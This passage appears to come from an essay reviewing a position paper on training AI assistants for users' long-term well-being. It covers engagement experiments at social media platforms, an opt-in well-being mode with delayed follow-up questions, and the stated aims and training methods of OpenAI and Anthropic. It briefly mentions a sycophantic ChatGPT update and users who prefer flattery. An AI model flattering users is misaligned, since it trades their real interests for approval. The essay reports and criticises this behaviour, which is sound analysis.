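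Some evidence from social media suggests that a short-term loss in engagement can turn into a gain. Facebook ranked posts for one group of users with fewer penalties for low quality, such as those for clickbait. After a month, these users were more active than others and viewed about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had more than recovered after three months. Platforms usually decide whether to launch a change based on experiments that last one or two weeks, so they could easily see the initial loss and miss the later gain. Still, these companies recovered their losses because people kept using the product. If an AI assistant's good advice helps a user make peace with their sister and the user then stops asking for advice, the company may never recover the lost revenue.

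### An opt-in well-being mode

*Position* proposes that companies offer at least one widely accessible mode that they train and test for users' long-term well-being. Users would opt in and choose a role for the assistant: a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. When the assistant disagreed, it would briefly explain why, and the user could overrule it. Users who consented to follow-up would get questions days or weeks later. The company would first use their answers to evaluate the mode, and would train on the answers only after showing that they were valid measures.

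The paper considers the objection that such follow-ups would be too noisy, too sparse and too intrusive to train on. It concedes that measurement is difficult but replies that companies already optimize for engagement and retention, which also affect people's lives and which nobody audits. On privacy, it recommends collecting as little data as possible, and only from people who opt in. This is a good argument for trying follow-ups, but it isn't evidence that they would work, because training on a noisy signal about the right thing can still produce a worse assistant than training on a clear signal about something slightly wrong.

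Requiring people to opt in also reduces the number who take part. According to an internal Meta document that Cunningham and colleagues cite, only 0.72% of people hid the "like" counts on posts when they had to opt in, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default. If 0.72% of the million conversations took place in a well-being mode, the developer could ask about all 7,200 of them, and a 28% response rate would produce about as many answers as the earlier plan. Prominent placement could help, since one platform increased the use of its controls as much as tenfold.

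People who choose a well-being mode are unlikely to be typical users, so their answers would be a poor guide for training the default assistant. This matters much less for training the mode itself, because they are the people who will use it. An opt-in mode also makes paternalism less of a worry, though *Position* concedes that labels and defaults can still steer users' choices. The mode does little for users who enjoy flattery and never turn it on, or for the people they write to.

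### What OpenAI and Anthropic have said

Both companies have aims that fit reflective training. In its August 2025 post, OpenAI said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether users leave having done what they came for, and that spending less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that it worked. In the same post, OpenAI said it hoped satisfied users would subscribe "for the long haul". OpenAI also said it had changed how it used feedback after the sycophantic update and was improving how it measured long-term usefulness, but it didn't explain how.

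The post says that more than 90 physicians helped OpenAI write scoring guides for long conversations, which gives the company considered judgments from experts instead of users. The post also introduced a reminder to take a break during long sessions. The reminder's two buttons read "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful", so a user who regretted the session could not report it there.

Anthropic comes closer to the idea of a reflective preference in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), which allows people to rely on Claude in ways they "would endorse on reflection". A user who asks for code may be happy never to learn how to write it, but one who has said they want to improve their skills may not be. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

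Anthropic calls Claude's constitution a crucial part of training, and The Decoder's *Anthropic rewrites Claude's rulebook to explain why values matter* reports that the company uses it to create synthetic training data. This method teaches Claude to estimate what a person would endorse without anyone having to ask that person. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to the constitution.

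| Company | Stated aim | Training method it has described |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Users make progress and then get back to their lives | Rewards for correctness, safety, following its specification and responses that users like |
| Anthropic | Users rely on Claude only in ways they would endorse on reflection | Synthetic data based on the constitution |

As of late 2026, neither company appears to have published a method for training on users' own later judgments, though they may collect such judgments privately. *Position* recommends that companies disclose what each mode optimizes for. They could also publish how many users they followed up, what share answered, and how often the later judgment differed from the first.

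Anthropic's standard would be fairly easy to test. The company could ask a random sample of people who rely heavily on Claude whether they endorse that reliance, ask them again a few months later, and compare their answers with Claude's predictions. If Claude often predicted that people would endorse a habit they wanted to break, Anthropic would know which conversations to collect more judgments about.
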